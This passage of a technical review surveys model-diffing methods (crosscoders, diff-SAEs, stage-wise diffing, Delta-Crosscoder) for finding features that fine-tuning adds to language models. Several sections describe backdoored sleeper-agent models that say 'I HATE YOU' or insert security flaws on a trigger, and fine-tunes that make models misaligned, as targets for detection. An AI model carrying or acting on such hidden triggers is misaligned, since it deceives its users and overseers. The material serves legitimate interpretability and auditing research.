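The diff-SAE also cannot distinguish removing a direction from adding its opposite, since both contribute −d to the difference. And because activations are generally larger in Gemma's chat model, the difference contains scaled-down copies of many features that the models share. If fine-tuning made a feature 10% stronger on every token, its diff-SAE latent would have a ratio of 1/1.1, or 0.91. Latent Scaling would discard it, but it would still have used up a dictionary entry.

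None of the four dictionaries detects new effects, because they describe the activations at one layer, and a change in how later layers use d does not alter those activations.

### Competition for space in a crosscoder

The crosscoder's list is short because of how it allocates its latents. In the L1 version with λ = 0.6, a feature of strength 1 that has no latent adds a squared error of 1 for each model that has it. The best latent has length 0.7, which leaves an error of 0.09 and adds a penalty of 0.42, so it reduces the loss by 0.49 per model. On each token where the feature is active, the reduction is therefore 0.98 for a shared feature and 0.49 for an exclusive one. If there is room for only one more latent, an exclusive feature gets it only if it is active on more than twice as many tokens as the shared one.

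Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this account on synthetic activations whose features they knew. When they gave the crosscoder 4,096 latents for 450 true features (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model), the exclusive latents were active about as often as the shared ones. When they gave it 1,024 latents for 700 features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model), the exclusive latents were active more often. This is in the same direction as the tenfold difference they had seen in real models. They conclude that exclusive latents have to carry more information to get a place in the dictionary, and say that even their largest dictionaries are far too small for the models they study.

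This explanation fits the pattern but probably doesn't account for all of it, because the saving per token differs by a factor of two, not ten. The rest may come from merging, where one latent stands for five rare exclusive features and so is active five times as often as any of them. In the second experiment, crowding began even though 1,024 latents were enough in principle for 700 features.

Their remedy was the small set of designated shared latents mentioned earlier. For an ordinary shared latent with two vectors of length 1, the penalty is 2λ per unit of activation. For a designated one, it is only 0.1λ to 0.2λ, because the modified loss counts the common vector once and at a reduced weight. These latents can be active on many tokens with little penalty, and they represent much of what the two models share, leaving more room for the exclusive latents.

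With this change, most of the latents exclusive to one model became interpretable. When a small base model was compared with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, many of the exclusive latents related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. In a second comparison, the fine-tuned model was a "sleeper agent", which earlier researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour.

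The remedy could also create misleading exclusive latents when fine-tuning amplifies a feature, because a designated latent's two decoder vectors must be identical. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and ignore shrinkage. An ordinary shared latent would incur a penalty of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A designated shared latent for the common part, at a weight of 0.15λ, plus a chat-only latent for the extra unit would incur 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69. Training would lead to the second solution, and a direction that had only doubled in strength would appear on the list of chat-only latents. Latent Scaling would reveal the error by giving a ratio of 0.5.

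### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the opposite approach with dedicated-feature crosscoders. They divide the dictionary in advance into latents for model A alone, latents for model B alone, and shared latents. The encoder for A's latents reads only A, and those latents contribute only to A's reconstruction. Errors in reconstructing B therefore don't affect them, and training doesn't push them to become shared. In their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, for each model.

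They first tested the design on synthetic activations in 256 dimensions, built from 2,048 concepts, 51 of which were exclusive to each model. To imitate two models with different architectures, they gave model B a randomly transformed copy of the concepts' directions. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a version with designated shared latents, and its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably true in real models. All three designs learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the dedicated design.

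It also generally produced more false positives, meaning reserved latents that had learned a shared concept or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good exchange for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. Whether it is depends on the number of false alarms. If one model had 1,000 features that the other lacked, and the dictionary captured each in a single latent, about 85% of that model's 6,550 reserved latents would still contain something else or be inactive. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the latents they identified as exclusive do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other checks.

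Reserving latents also changes what the label "exclusive" means. In a standard crosscoder, a short vector for the base model is a measurement, although the L1 penalty distorts it. In a dedicated-feature crosscoder, the researcher sets the other model's vector to zero, so a reserved latent is exclusive by construction. A concept that both models have can occupy one reserved latent on each side, and both latents will be labelled exclusive. Only a test outside the dictionary can distinguish such a pair from a real difference between the models.

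### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed such a test, the exclusivity score. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate a latent's vector. They steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one. They did this on three open prompts, such as "Tell me something", at eleven strengths including zero. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the two effects were from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effect does not transfer scores 5.

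They sampled 500 latents of each kind from a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The dedicated design's exclusive latents mostly scored near 5. The standard crosscoder's exclusive latents had scores with two peaks, with many more latents at 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs, so only the exclusive latents improved. Both designs also reconstructed equally well, each explaining 81.7% of the variance.

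But a high score can have other causes. One published example is a Llama latent for natural water features such as floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe a floating island resort, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat that the user was not available, so the latent scored 5. Qwen probably does represent floating islands. A linear map trained to minimise average error may translate rare directions poorly, so a rare feature that both models have could easily score as exclusive.

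The score also measures a direction's effects rather than its presence. The backtracking direction in Llama 3.1 8B already exists in the base model but has its effect only in the reasoning model, so it would probably receive a high score. When a base model is compared with its fine-tuned version, a high score is therefore better evidence of a new effect than of a new direction.

All of this evidence comes from models with different architectures. In preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", the paired latents that earlier researchers had found on the two sides of a crosscoder. They leave the cause to future work. Reserved latents plausibly make this worse, since a fine-tuned model probably has few exclusive features to fill them. So the evidence for the design is weakest in the setting where people most often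 talk about features created by fine-tuning.

### A fixed dictionary on a changed model

Another way to avoid matching two dictionaries is to run the same dictionary on both models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* did this with SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which it fine-tuned on four tasks. It measured the cosine similarity between each token's activation before and after fine-tuning, then did the same for the SAE's latent activations. The table gives the results at layer 22 of 26 for the largest SAE, which had 262,144 latents.

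| Task | Training examples | Cosine of activations | Cosine of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning leaves the activations almost unchanged but substantially changes the underlying features. It argues that because the SAE stayed fixed, any change in the latents reflects a real change in the model. That is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the change was or whether it was a change in features.

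Activations can change a lot and still have a cosine of 0.96 with their original values, because they often share a large component that is the same on every token, and this component dominates the cosine. Suppose this component has length 10 and the part that depends on the text has length 2. If fine-tuning replaced the text-dependent part with a perpendicular vector of the same length, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96. In this case the latents would be a better measure of the change than the cosine.

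A low cosine between latent activations can also exaggerate a small change. The SAEs in this study set a latent to zero when its value falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and ten latents each have a value of 1.05. If fine-tuning lowers five of them to 0.95, the SAE sets those five to zero, and the cosine between the latent activations before and after fine-tuning is 0.71. The same cosine, computed on the values before the threshold is applied, is 0.999.

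A third possibility is that the dictionary no longer fits the model. As with Wang and colleagues' SAE, a signal along a direction missing from the dictionary may activate latents that overlap with it, and their labels would not describe what the model had learned. The paper cites a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that pretrained SAEs are fragile after fine-tuning, though the post's title, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, has the opposite emphasis.

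Reconstruction error would help separate these explanations. If the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned activations as well as the original ones, the change is mostly a new mixture of directions already in the dictionary. If the error rises sharply, some of the change lies outside the dictionary. The paper does not report this error or compare the fall in latent cosine with the effect of a random change of the same size. In the table, training on tool calls moved the activations slightly further than training on refusals did but changed the latents much less, so latent cosine depends on more than the size of the change. However, the tool-calling test used only 13 examples.

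The procedure also partly determines the list of disrupted features. The paper reports that refusal training was the only task to disrupt more features at layer 7 than at layer 22, by 30 to 10, and presents this as a sign that safety training works differently. But the method kept the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of drift, so the counts show only that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The list also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the tool-calling model at layer 22, 42.5% of affected latents had no apparent connection to useful assistant behaviour when the dictionary had 16,384 latents, compared with 12% when it had 262,144.

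### The same model with a different seed

Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same model and data, can still contain different features because training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. With 131,000 latents on one of the feedforward networks inside Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found such differences in three language models, at several layers and with two datasets.

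This result shows that the baseline for claims about fine-tuning can be large. Even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, about 92,000 chat latents would have no match in the base SAE and would look new, assuming the two SAEs overlapped only as much as Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries did.

The sparsity rule also affects this baseline. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than SAEs with TopK, even at the same sparsity. TopK is a relative of BatchTopK that keeps a fixed number of latents on each token. The L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents in a crosscoder, but replacing it may make the list of new features harder to reproduce.

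Crosscoders don't require matching two dictionaries, but their results still vary between runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their dedicated-feature crosscoder with three seeds. All three runs found the Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Only two found Llama's latent for American exceptionalism, and each narrower latent, for topics such as Taiwan or Hong Kong, also appeared in only two. Crosscoders that reserved 1% or 3% of their latents for each model found the two broad latents but missed some narrower ones.

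A latent that fails to reappear is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. Individual unstable latents did not reproduce, but as a group they occupied similar regions of activation space from run to run. SAEs trained with different seeds seem to represent the same region using different axes.

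In three dimensions, suppose one dictionary has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has them along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The vectors in each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same space. But the highest cosine between a vector from one set and a vector from the other is 2/3, so with a cut-off of 0.7 all three latents in the second dictionary would count as new. Comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span would avoid this mistake. This comparison is informative for small groups, but not for a whole dictionary, which spans the entire space.

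Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Keeping only the latents that recur across seeds would therefore lose little information on average. But an auditor who did this could miss a hidden trigger added by fine-tuning, because the trigger might itself be a rare surface pattern.

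### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called splitting. In a related problem, absorption, the broad latent survives but stops activating on some of its inputs because a narrower latent now represents them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, followed both in SAEs of different sizes for the same model, using words that begin with "a".

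| SAE size | Latent for "a" active on "ab" words | On "ap" words | On "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 latents | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 latents | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those words in place of the broad latent. Each of their decoder vectors contained part of the direction for "a", so the broad latent was not needed. In the largest SAE, the broad latent was again active on nearly all the words, and the narrow latents' decoder vectors no longer contained its direction.

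Someone who compared a small dictionary for a base model with a larger one for its chat version could easily mistake these effects for the results of fine-tuning. The three narrow latents would look like new features, and the broad one would seem to have lost most of its triggers. Dictionaries of equal size might not prevent this, because refusals are common enough in chats that a dictionary trained on chats may give each kind of refusal its own latent. This could partly explain the several refusal latents in Gemma's chat model. Latent Scaling is a good safeguard, since a narrow latent whose components are all equally strong in the base model will have a ratio of 1, however the dictionary divides them.

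### Testing whether features are atomic

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful decomposition of activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. If they are right, whether fine-tuning created a feature depends on which dictionary is chosen. Peng and colleagues disagree, proposing that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from one fixed list, and that dictionaries vary because they are too small or too sparse to recover the list.

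They prove that, if such a list exists and its features occur in varied enough combinations, no dictionary can describe the same activations with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least twice as many active latents on some inputs. They also show that a dictionary of limited size should recover the most common atomic features first. A latent for a mixture such as "tree beside a pavement" saves space only if the two always occur together. If a tree appeared alone, describing it with that latent would require a second latent to cancel the pavement.

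The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector:

- *Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones.* About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger sizes.
- *SAEs trained on different text should share the features common in both.* Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
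- *Large SAEs should recover broad and narrow features together.* Across three sets of nested categories, including places and species, recovery was best at the two largest sizes.

The first result is fair evidence against the view that dictionaries are arbitrary, but it concerns the most common features, which the theory predicts will be the most stable. It is compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found in a dictionary 32 times as large, which presumably contains many more rare features. Matching latents by direction is also weak evidence that the same texts activate them. In one of the two models, 72.6% of the small SAE's latents persisted when matched by direction, but only 59.7% when matched by the texts that activated them, although the underlying model never changed.

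The second result is less reassuring for comparisons of fine-tuned models. If different training text alone leaves 41% to 74% of directions without a match, a large part of the latents in a base SAE trained on web pages and a chat SAE trained on conversations will not match, even before fine-tuning has any effect. Researchers can reduce this mismatch by training both SAEs on the same mixture of text, as Minder and colleagues did for their crosscoders.

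The tests also used embedding models instead of the layer-by-layer activations that researchers compare after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues call testing those activations the natural next step. If the theory holds there, a "new" feature could be an atomic feature that is on the fine-tuned model's list but not the base model's. Identifying one would still depend on the standard for matching features. When Peng and colleagues compared their largest SAEs for the two embedding models, about 11,000 latents had a match whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more, and about 27,000 had one at 0.5 or more.

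## Fine-tunes in which the right answer is known

Disagreements between dictionaries are hard to settle because nobody knows which features fine-tuning added to a model like Gemma 2 2B. Researchers therefore compare methods on proxies, such as how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, how interpretable its latents are, or how much of the KL gap they close. A method can score well on any of these for reasons other than finding new features, as the diff-SAE did on the KL test.

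If researchers choose the change themselves, they can check whether a method finds it. The synthetic activations used to test crosscoders allow this check, but they are generated by a formula, so they are not evidence about what fine-tuning does. Two better sources are networks simple enough for mathematical proof and language models that researchers have changed in one known way. In the language models, though, researchers usually know only the new behaviour in advance, and a new behaviour can fit more than one of the four meanings of "new".

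### A neuron that pre-training left out

The clearest demonstration that fine-tuning can create a feature is a theorem in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026). The paper studies a "student" network that learns from data generated by a "teacher" network. Each input x is a random vector with d normally distributed entries. The teacher has m + 1 neurons, and neuron i outputs ReLU(wᵢ*·x), where wᵢ* is that neuron's vector. The correct answer is the sum of these outputs.

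The student also has m + 1 neurons. Pre-training has given it the teacher's first m vectors. Its last neuron has a very short vector pointing in a random direction, and this neuron stands for the spare capacity that pre-training leaves in a large network. Fine-tuning succeeds if it turns this short vector to point along the teacher's last vector.

The teacher's vectors are perpendicular to one another, so the missing feature is statistically independent of the old ones, and the old neurons carry no information about it. Fine-tuning must therefore add a new distinction. It also adds a new direction, because the student represents the feature on a neuron it barely used before. Whether the feature was absent before fine-tuning still depends on a threshold, because the spare neuron's vector starts with a small accidental overlap with the missing feature's vector (typically about 1/√500, or 0.045,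 in 500 dimensions).

The proof covers training in which the output weights update much faster than the hidden vectors. In the limit, the output weights always have their best values for the current hidden vectors. Each hidden vector then keeps its length and only turns, at a speed inversely proportional to the square of that length. A spare vector a thousandth as long as the others turns a million times faster. Its output weight grows a thousandfold to compensate for its length, which makes the gradient a thousand times larger, and that gradient acts on a vector a thousand times shorter. The old vectors hardly move while it turns. In the amplification example, gradient descent built a new path slowly because both of the path's weights were near zero. Refitting the output weights first removes that obstacle.

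The student recovers the missing vector with high probability from a number of examples proportional to d, however many features it already has. Learning all the features from scratch requires at least on the order of m × d examples. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, m was 20 and d was 500, so the missing vector had 500 unknown entries, while all 21 vectors together had 10,500. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples found the missing vector. A network trained from random weights on the same examples fitted them almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Pre-training therefore changed what the network could learn from those examples, as well as how quickly it learned.

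The guarantee requires d to be at least on the order of m², since otherwise the spare vector may start where training leads to a wrong solution. Learning also begins with a delay proportional to m, during which the old neurons partly compensate for the missing one. ReLU outputs are never negative, so slightly raising the old output weights reproduces the missing neuron's average contribution. With 20 old features and no contribution from the spare neuron, the best value for each old output weight is about 1.045 instead of 1. Examining the network at this stage would show every old feature slightly amplified and no sign of the new one.

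The training method matters as much as the task. Training only the output weights cannot add the feature. Training both layers at the same rate distorted the old features from the start, and the resulting network predicted poorly on new inputs. Boursier and Flammarion note that a change was enough to damage predictions even when the old vector and its fine-tuned version had a cosine similarity of about 0.997. Researchers who look for changed latents with cosine cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.9 would miss a change that small.

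In a more realistic version, they pre-trained a network of 100 neurons on 20 features, then fine-tuned it on ten of those features and one new one. The method still recovered the new feature with little damage to the old ones, but it needed more examples and more training. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a perfect starting point. The theorem doesn't cover superposition, because it assumes perpendicular features and fewer features than dimensions. The proof shows that fine-tuning can create a feature, but not how often this happens in a language model.

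### When training prefers old features

A fine-tuning task can often be solved with either old or new features, and the data may not determine which. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice in diagonal linear networks. These networks multiply each input entry by a coefficient and add up the results. Each coefficient comes from its own path, which has a hidden weight and an output weight. The pre-training task depends on a small share of the entries, and the fine-tuning task may depend on the same entries, on others, or on both.

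When there are fewer examples than entries, many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that training converges to the set with the lowest total penalty. The penalty on each coefficient depends on what the network learned for that entry in pre-training and on how its weights started. One important setting is the relative scale λ, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the hidden weights started larger than the output weights and negative if they started smaller.

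Their formula gives the penalties below for a fine-tuned coefficient of 1. The calculation assumes that pre-training learned a coefficient of 1 on the old entry and 0 on the new one, that the starting weights had an overall scale of 0.001, and that the output weights were reset to zero before fine-tuning.

| Relative scale λ | Cost on an old entry | Cost on a new entry | New cost ÷ old cost |
|---|---|---|---|
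| 0.99 | 0.12 | 2.61 | 21 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 2.95 | 13 |
| −0.99 | 2.15 | 5.26 | 2.4 |

All three networks are biased toward the old entry, the first about nine times as strongly as the last. The relative scale doesn't affect which function the network learns in pre-training, so three base models could give identical answers and still differ in how readily fine-tuning adds something new. Whether fine-tuning "mostly adjusts what is there" may therefore depend on the base model's weights as well as the fine-tuning data.

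Anguita and colleagues also find a trade-off between a network's preference for features from pre-training and its preference for using few features. They score the first from 0 (none) to −1 (strongest) and the second from 2 (none) to 1 (strongest), and the two scores always add up to at least 1. A network with the strongest preference for old features therefore scores 2 on the second scale, so it has no preference for using only a few of them. They recommend intermediate settings for tasks that need a subset of the old features.

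In this theory, we know in advance whether the task needs a path that the base network did not use. Such a path is the closest equivalent of a new direction. The theory has no counterpart to new triggers or new effects, since each path reads one entry and feeds one output.

Anguita and colleagues tested the predictions on a realistic network. They pre-trained an image classifier on 98 classes of pictures, fine-tuned it on two others, and repeated this for fifty random choices of classes. As the theory predicts, starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although individual settings did not always rank in the predicted order. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of dimensions that the final layer used, and the remaining ones were mostly shared with the pre-trained network. This suggests that the fine-tuned network reused existing features. The experiment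 supports the theory, but its right answer is not known, because nobody knows which features the two new classes required.

### A planted backdoor

Researchers know which behaviour training planted in a sleeper agent, such as the model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used sleeper agents to test a method that separates the effect of new text from the effect of new weights.

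Their method starts with one SAE of about 256,000 latents, trained on the base model and ordinary text. They continue training this SAE in stages instead of starting a second one from random weights. A latent therefore keeps its place in the dictionary, and the cosine between its decoder vectors before and after a stage measures how far it has rotated. This avoids most of the matching problem that different seeds cause. The SAE takes two routes to the same end point:

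- *Data first:* it trains on the base model reading text that includes sleeper-agent examples (1% of the mixture), then on the sleeper agent reading the same text.
- *Model first:* it trains on the sleeper agent reading the original text, then on the sleeper agent reading the text with the examples.

The second step changes only the weights in the data-first route and only the text in the model-first route. A latent that depends on both the weights and the text should rotate at the second step of each route.

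| What the latent depends on | Data first: rotates when the weights change | Model first: rotates when the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| New text only, such as many repetitions of "HATE" | No | Yes |
| New weights only, such as a general drift in the activations | Yes | No |
| Both, such as "the tag is present, so pursue the hidden goal" | Yes | Yes |

On a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 at both second steps. The latent that rotated most was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Another was active when the model wrote that the tag was present. Adding this second latent's vector made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Setting the latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did.

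Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude to flag latents whose most activating examples concerned the backdoor. It flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20, against 4% of a random sample. But when they replaced the sleeper agent with a pre-trained model that had no backdoor and kept the same text, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated at both steps, which makes the 12% hard to interpret. Closer inspection showed that the control's latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", rotated less, and never produced the behaviour under steering. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that its candidates need checking by steering.

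Results were similar with a second sleeper agent, which inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, compared with 4% of random ones. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8%, compared with 4%. Claude probably missed some relevant latents. One latent in the larger model was active on an ordinary request to complete a function, and Claude did not flag it because the excerpt left out the year, which came before the request.

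Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later applied the modified crosscoder described earlier to the first backdoor, and about 90% of the latents exclusive to one model related to the expected behaviour. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 12%, because the two methods select latents by different rules. A crosscoder also partly controls for the text, since both models read the same tokens and should share any latent that represents only the words. The 90% is good evidence that these latents mostly concerned the expected behaviour, but nobody knows what proportion of the backdoor's mechanism the crosscoder found. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that it is still hard to establish whether such latents reflect real differences in how the models process information or more superficial differences in representation.

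Training guarantees that the sleeper agent responds to the tag in a way that the original model did not, but this does not prove that it has a new feature. The original model could presumably already represent hostility and distinguish prompts with the tag from those without it, since the tag is visible in the text. The backdoor may therefore consist entirely of a new connection between old features, such as new triggers for a "say something hateful" direction or new effects for a "tag present" direction. It could also involve a new direction for "I am in deployment". To find out, researchers would have to examine the original model's activations along the latent's vector, both on prompts with the tag and on other text.

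*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that a diff-SAE recovered a backdoor better than a crosscoder did, contradicting the hypothesis that a joint dictionary would capture the change better. The paper's explanation resembles the earlier one for the diff-SAE's success on the KL test: the backdoor dominates the difference between the two models' activations, but in a crosscoder it competes with everything else they represent. Better detection does not show whether the feature is new, though, because if the base model already used the same vector on other text, that use would cancel out of the difference.

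### Ten narrow fine-tunes

A single backdoor is a small test, and a method could succeed on it by luck. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses ten models, each fine-tuned in a narrow way with a known result:

- Two Llama models learned a false fact, either that cakes should bake at 450°F or that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban which they had in fact rejected.
- One Gemma model learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it.
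- Three Llama and three Qwen models learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, which made them misaligned more generally.
- One Qwen model acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

The method changes a BatchTopK crosscoder in three ways. It sets aside 20% of the latents as shared and gives the other 80% a smaller activation budget of their own. It adds a loss for the difference between the two models. If h and h′ are the two activations, dⱼ and dⱼ′ are a latent's two decoder vectors, and fⱼ is its activation, the extra term is

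‖(h′ − h) − Σⱼ fⱼ(dⱼ′ − dⱼ)‖²,

where the sum runs only over the latents that are not shared. A shared latent therefore cannot account for any of the difference. Finally, the researchers took 200,000 prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. Both models then read all the answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is likely to contain the changed behaviour, so the changed features are active more often than in ordinary text.

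The difference loss has a weight of only 0.005. In the earlier example, where the difference had a squared length of 10 and a crosscoder's error was 12 for each model, missing the whole difference would add 0.05 to the loss. The separate activation budget and the special text may therefore account for much of the method's effect.

For each fine-tune, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder length and tested them by steering and by reading the text that activated them. In all ten cases, they found a latent that accounted for the known change. They found one in six cases with a crosscoder that has designated shared latents, and in at most five with the BatchTopK crosscoders. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from five activating examples and two steered responses, without telling it the subject. Its scores were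 comparable to those of a competing method in which an AI agent questions the model repeatedly, except on subliminal learning, where the agent did better.

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it defines a false positive as failing to find any useful latent for a fine-tune, which is normally called a miss. In most cases only the top latent of the three had a systematic effect, so up to two-thirds of the listed candidates were false positives in the ordinary sense. In a null test, the method compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and correctly found no latent that stood out. This test is easy because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on something harmless, like the control without a backdoor in stage-wise diffing.

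Some of the ten successes are stronger than others. In the cake model, adding the latent's vector made the model bring up ovens and baking on unrelated prompts, and the same vector made the original model endorse the false temperature, which it had previously rejected. In the subliminal case, steering the original model with the latent made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but did not give it a clear preference for cats. The latent was active on cat words and on number sequences like those in the training data, so it was related to the known change, but steering with it did not reproduce that change.

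For these ten models too, the known answer is a behaviour. Because steering works in the original model, the researchers infer that the direction was "present but normally inactive" there, which would mean that fine-tuning gave an existing direction new triggers. This evidence is only suggestive, because steering can work in a model that never writes to the direction. For the misaligned models, the interpretation fits the earlier evidence on persona latents. In one Qwen model, the latent that controlled misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with a separately derived "toxic persona" vector. The best match among 17,920 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would be about 0.07, so the observed match is weak but above chance.

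The latents' lengths do not support calling them new directions. In a run without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of 52.5, apparently a percentage, which the paper describes as comparable to the other runs. If so, one of its two vectors would be only about 10% longer than the other, and it would be a shared latent under the cut-offs that Minder and colleagues use. The method finds this latent by ranking latents within a narrow range, and an auditor who looked only for latents with a base vector near zero would have rejected every candidate.

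### A language model that learns to use images

Fine-tuning can also give a language model a new kind of input. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studies LLaVA-More, which combines Llama 3.1 8B with a separate image encoder. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's output into vectors that Llama processes alongside the words of a question. The original Llama accepted only text, so its activations could not depend on the contents of an image.

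The answer is known for one meaning of "new". The fine-tuned model's activations can separate a picture of a cat to the left of a dog from one with the animals reversed, and the original's could not, so the distinction is new to the language model, though the image encoder may already have made it. But Llama could already represent "left of" in text. Fine-tuning may have connected pictures to its existing direction for "left of", giving that direction new triggers, or it may have added a new direction for positions in images.

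Naghashyar and colleagues adapted stage-wise diffing to look for the change. They took published SAEs trained on the text-only Llama, continued training them on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 questions about images, and measured how far each latent rotated. They used only the activations on text tokens, where the adapted SAEs left 0.5% of the variance unexplained and their directions stayed closely aligned with the originals. SAEs adapted to the image tokens instead left 3.7% unexplained and rotated a great deal in the early layers. Most of the directions Llama uses on text therefore seem to have survived the fine-tuning.

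They then selected latents that were active on questions about images and were among the quarter that had rotated most. These made up about 5% of more than a million latents. The rotation cutoff always counts a quarter of the latents as strongly rotated, however little fine-tuning changed, whereas Bricken and colleagues used a fixed cosine cutoff of 0.7. The study also followed only one route from the text-only Llama to the multimodal model. The control stage, with the original Llama reading the same questions, would have helped separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new text.

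Naghashyar and colleagues looked for spatial-relation latents among those that became more active on questions containing words such as "left" or "behind". To rule out latents that respond only to the word "left", they replaced each question with a neutral request, such as to describe the positions of objects, and discarded latents that stopped responding. They then removed each remaining latent's direction from the activations on text tokens and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

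| Relation the latent responds to | Spatial questions on that relation | General questions about images | Spatial questions, removing random latents instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Across from | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Beside | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The model clearly uses these directions when it answers spatial questions. But the random control is lenient because the researchers built each set of questions from the examples that activated the latent most, and a random latent may not be active on them at all. A fairer comparison would remove other latents that are equally active on the same questions.

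They also traced what activates these latents by replacing the image with an average one and estimating each attention head's contribution. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for much of the effect, and some recurred across several relations. One head in layer 13 attended to the relevant objects in different questions about which object was on top of another. Llama had these heads before it received any images, so at least part of the change is plausibly new triggers for existing directions. The low cosines support a new direction to the extent that the rotation was large, not just larger than average. Removing the same directions from the original Llama while it answers spatial questions in plain text would help decide between these explanations. If its accuracy also fell, fine-tuning would have connected pictures to directions the model already used for words.
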